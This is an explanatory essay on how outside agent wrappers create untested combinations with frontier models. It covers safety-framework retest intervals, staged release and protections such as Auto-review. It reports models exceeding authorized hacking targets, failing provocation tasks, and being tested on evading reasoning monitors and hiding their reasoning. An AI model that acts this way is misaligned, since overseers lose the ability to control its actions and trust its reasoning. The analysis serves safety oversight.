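Christiano leaned towards approval mainly because he expected agents to be easier to understand than larger models. Agents in 2023 split a job into steps that people could read, and a good wrapper could do the job with a weaker model. This part of the argument is somewhat weaker now, because developers have since trained models to do more of the planning themselves. OpenAI also found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's in tests that asked the models to evade monitoring, although Astra still seemed to struggle to hide the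 reasoning it needed for complex tasks.

The guess of half a day is probably too high for 2026 as well. Christiano noted that the time regained later must average zero across all kinds of progress, since speeding everything up by a day brings the future forward by a day. Speeding up a neglected area slows its later progress somewhat, while speeding up an area with heavy investment accelerates later progress further. In early 2023, volunteers and small companies built most agents. OpenAI and Anthropic now sell them, so fewer easy improvements are left.

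### Combinations nobody tested

The alignment researcher Seth Herd was more alarmed by the first agents. In a spring 2023 post, he gave ten reasons why they would change AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He said he was "suddenly unsure of everything in alignment". He expected an internet full of these bots within a year, and thought preventing hostile ones would ultimately require very strong global monitoring, including breaking all encryption.

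Readers replied that breaking encryption would wreck the internet without solving the problem. One suggested that OpenAI could monitor its own models instead. It is also not clear that the bots arrived on schedule, and Herd later wrote that progress had been a bit slower than he expected. He had also seen an advantage in agents that think in English, because people can read their thoughts.

Herd's worry was that so many people could now build agents. There is a narrower argument about testing, which does not depend on his forecasts:

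1. A developer tests a model with the affordances that its testers give it at the time.
2. Outsiders add other affordances before the developer tests the model again.
3. People therefore use combinations of model and affordances that nobody has tested for danger.

Testers can weaken the first premise by giving the model better tools than the public has, switching off its safety training and assuming that outsiders will find improvements. Companies vary in how much of this they do.

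The second premise requires distinguishing new agents from new models in existing agents. OpenAI could not have tested GPT-4 in AutoGPT before releasing it, because AutoGPT did not exist yet. But Devin and OpenClaw were available long before Astra, so OpenAI could have tested Astra in either one. A model usually gets release-day support because the agent already exists, which makes the combination easier to foresee. Testers have more trouble foreseeing a feature that nobody has built yet, such as the link between WhatsApp and a home computer that Steinberger made in an hour.

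Each user's mix of files, accounts and software is different, so almost every combination of these with a model is untested, but almost all of them are harmless. A developer mainly needs to test affordances that remove an obstacle to serious harm. For example, if a model can plan a fraud but can't move money, testing it with a payment tool matters far more than testing it with a calendar.

Testers can't always tell in advance which affordance will matter, though. Steinberger's agent used a general tool for running commands to find an OpenAI key and spend money on a transcription. A tester who checked only for payment tools would have missed that the agent could spend money.

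### From fixed intervals to triggers

Many developers now publish a frontier safety framework, which describes how they will test their models for severe risks and respond to the results. Two early frameworks set testing intervals in months.

In the first version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, Google aimed to test its models after every three months of progress in fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) and after every sixfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with better methods. The tests were meant to warn Google while a model was still that far from a dangerous level. Google's definition of a model's capabilities included anything that "reasonably foreseeable" fine-tuning and scaffolding could add.

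Anthropic also began with a three-month interval between rounds of tests. According to its online change log (Anthropic, 2026), one round finished three days late because staff were improving their methods. In October 2024 the company lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. It also admitted that some tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step. An outsider could therefore have used a common method to get better results from the model than Anthropic's testers did.

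Anthropic judged the risk that it had badly underestimated its models to be low. In a discussion of *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, an employee who had worked on the policy clarified that the tests had significantly underestimated the models, but that the models were so far below the danger thresholds that better tests were unlikely to have shown them crossing those thresholds. A critic in the same discussion wanted a firm promise to run full tests at least every six months, since Anthropic had promised only to check "routinely" whether a full test was due.

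The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* called for a full assessment after six months of accumulated improvements, which it said included agent scaffolding. Anthropic used calendar time because it had no good way to measure how much the improvements added. Testers were to consider the scaffolding a realistic attacker could use and informally forecast how much results might improve by the next round of testing. The company also left some margin in case someone fine-tuned or stole the model in the following months, but said these effects were very difficult to estimate.

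The 2026 versions rely less on the calendar:

| Framework | When the developer tests or reports again |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Tests every 3 months |
| Google, May 2024 | Tests every 3 months of fine-tuning progress, or after a sixfold rise in effective compute |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Tests after 6 months of improvements, or a fourfold rise in effective compute |
| Google, April 2026 | Tests before a new frontier model's first outside release, and again if a later version is more capable in a way that could change the risk |
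| Anthropic, July 2026 | Publishes a risk report every 3 to 6 months |

Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) was the newest version that Google DeepMind's *The Frontier Safety Framework* listed in late July. Google seeks to test models with scaffolding like that which other people are likely to build, and sets "alert thresholds" low enough to give warning before the next assessment. It also acknowledges that outsiders may put far more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than Google puts into assessing the risk. But the main trigger for another assessment is a more capable version of the model. If outsiders build much better scaffolding for an unchanged model, Google may test the model again but has not promised to.

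Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) leaves a similar gap. It requires each risk report to cover every model the public can use and to include test results, but it sets no interval for repeating the tests, so a report could rely on old results. Anthropic must publish an extra analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, but not when an outsider releases a significantly more capable agent.

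### What twelve companies had promised

Most companies had promised less than these two. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria drawn partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%.

One criterion was whether a company explained how later additions to a model, including scaffolding, would affect its tests. Seven of the twelve companies scored 10% or less. Anthropic and Microsoft scored highest, at 50% each. Microsoft had promised to test its models at least every six months to see what fine-tuning and tooling had added, which is close to a scheduled check on new scaffolding.

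Seven companies also scored 10% or less on how often they would test. Anthropic got full marks for setting intervals in both time and computing power, and the South Korean company Naver got 90% for promising tests every three months or after a sixfold rise in performance. Nine companies scored 10% or less on having a process for finding new kinds of risk after release, which is when outsiders' agents would reveal them.

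METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of the same companies from the same month, gives a more favourable picture. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, found that nine of the twelve policies covered the frequency of tests and seven covered efforts to draw out a model's full abilities. The results differ because METR recorded whether a topic appeared, while Stelling and colleagues scored how much the company had committed to. At least four of the nine policies that mentioned frequency must have received 10% or less for it from Stelling and colleagues.

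These scores are for written promises, and a company may test more often than it has promised. Both comparisons came out before the 2026 versions of Anthropic's and Google's frameworks, so Anthropic's full marks are for a policy it has since rewritten.

### How long a combination stays untested

Suppose a developer finishes testing a model on the day it first gives outsiders access, and tests it again R days later with the agents that are public by then. If the first outside agent appears after L days, people can use it for R − L days before the developer tests the model with it.

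L was 16 days for GPT-4 and AutoGPT's public launch in 2023, and zero for Astra and Devin in 2026. The values of R below come from the three- and six-month intervals in Anthropic's and Google's policies, so the results illustrate the size of the effect but don't show how OpenAI tested either model.

| Time between tests | 2023 lag of 16 days | 2026 lag of 0 days |
|---|---|---|
| R = 90 days | 74 days untested | 90 days untested |
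| R = 180 days | 164 days untested | 180 days untested |

The shorter lag adds 16 days to the untested period, while doubling the time between tests adds 90. A developer can therefore reduce the risk from untested combinations much more by testing often than by slowing outsiders down.

The formula works only when the lag is shorter than the interval between tests. If developers test every 90 days and an agent appears on day 100, it appears ten days after one test and 80 days before the next. An agent that took much longer to build than AutoGPT can therefore go untested for longer than AutoGPT would have. If new affordances keep appearing at random times, their average wait is half the testing interval, or 45 days for three-month tests and 90 days for six-month tests, regardless of how quickly they were built.

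Some details would change the totals. Developers usually finish testing before release, and each day between the test and the release shortens the untested period by a day. But new tests take time. Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed about a month for them and the decision that followed, which could extend 180 days to about 210.

The calculation also assumes that testers use the new agents. If they repeat the old tests with the old tools, the combination remains untested even after the retest. If a framework sets no retest interval for an unchanged model, R is undefined and the untested period has no fixed end.

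### Releasing a model gradually

A short lag makes it harder to release a model to the public gradually. In March 2023, people could chat with GPT-4 for two weeks before AutoGPT launched, and few of them had the API access needed to run an agent on it. In September 2026, Astra reached OpenClaw, whose users had already connected their email, files and chat accounts, within days. A developer that wants to watch a few agents before there are many has to give staged access before the public release.

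That works only if the first users include people who build agents and the developer studies what happens. OpenAI had a chance to do this during its 13-day preview of GPT-5.6, because a test version of OpenClaw supported the model at least a week before the API opened. Thirteen days is long enough to run a popular agent through a set of prepared tasks, but too short to find out what people will attach to the model over the following six months.

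Google's 2026 framework allows early access before the safety assessment for low-risk releases, such as one to a few trusted testers, if the responsible managers accept the risk. Those testers might then use a combination of model and agent software that Google has not assessed. But if they are few and report back, Google can learn from their agents what to test before everyone else gets the model.

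A developer can also release abilities in stages, as OpenAI did with writing exploits for security flaws. Astra itself refuses to write them, so the limit applies in OpenClaw as well as in Codex, unless someone finds a way around it.

### Protections that stay behind

Other protections are part of the developer's wrapper, so an outsider who connects the model to a different wrapper may lose them. OpenAI's September 2026 scores suggest how much losing them can matter.

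OpenAI gave several models computer tasks chosen to provoke misbehaviour. It ran the models in a generic wrapper based on the computer-use tools in its own and Anthropic's APIs. The wrapper lacked two protections that users of Codex and ChatGPT Work normally have: a policy on when the agent must ask for confirmation, and Auto-review, an automatic check that can refuse an agent's actions. OpenAI also published scores, where lower is better, for its own two models with Auto-review.

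| Model | Failures in the generic wrapper | Failures with Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22.0% | 4.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 18.3% | Not reported |
| Claude Opus 5 | 11.5% | Not reported |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.5% | Not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.4% | 1.8% |

Auto-review lowered Sol's failure rate by about 80%. It lowered Astra's by only 25%, because Astra seldom failed even without it. Astra without Auto-review also did better than Sol with it. Most of Sol's protection was therefore in software that an outsider might not have, while most of Astra's was in the model.

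A second test supports the same conclusion. OpenAI gave both models difficult or impossible hacking tasks without the safeguards it uses in its products. Sol went beyond its authorized target 48% of the time, and Astra never did.

The failure rates are far higher than ordinary users should expect, because OpenAI chose tasks meant to provoke failures. OpenAI did not say whether both columns used the same wrapper, so Auto-review may not explain the whole difference. It noted that Codex's more complex set-up can change how often a model makes mistakes. If so, Astra's 2.4% might not hold in another wrapper, especially one with access to a user's email and bank account.

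How well a protection travels depends on where it operates:

| Protection | Where it operates | In an outsider's wrapper |
|---|---|---|
| Training to respect limits | In the model | Present, but may work less well with unfamiliar tools |
| Monitoring of reasoning and actions | On OpenAI's servers | Present, and stops the task if it finds a problem |
| Auto-review and confirmation policy | In OpenAI's own products | Absent unless the outsider adds an equivalent |

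The monitoring works slightly differently for outsiders. In ChatGPT or Codex, a user may be able to review a paused action and continue, but in the API the task stops. When people download a model and run it themselves, nothing passes through the company's servers, so the only safeguard left is the model's safety training, which the new owner can try to remove by training the model further.

Some outsiders build their own checks. Claude Code asks for permission before risky actions, whichever model it runs. Programmers who rent OpenAI's agent loop can also have a model approve or refuse tool requests. But OpenAI tested different checks in September. For someone who runs GPT-5.6 Sol in another company's wrapper, the 22.0% score is a more relevant starting point than the 4.3% until somebody tests that combination.
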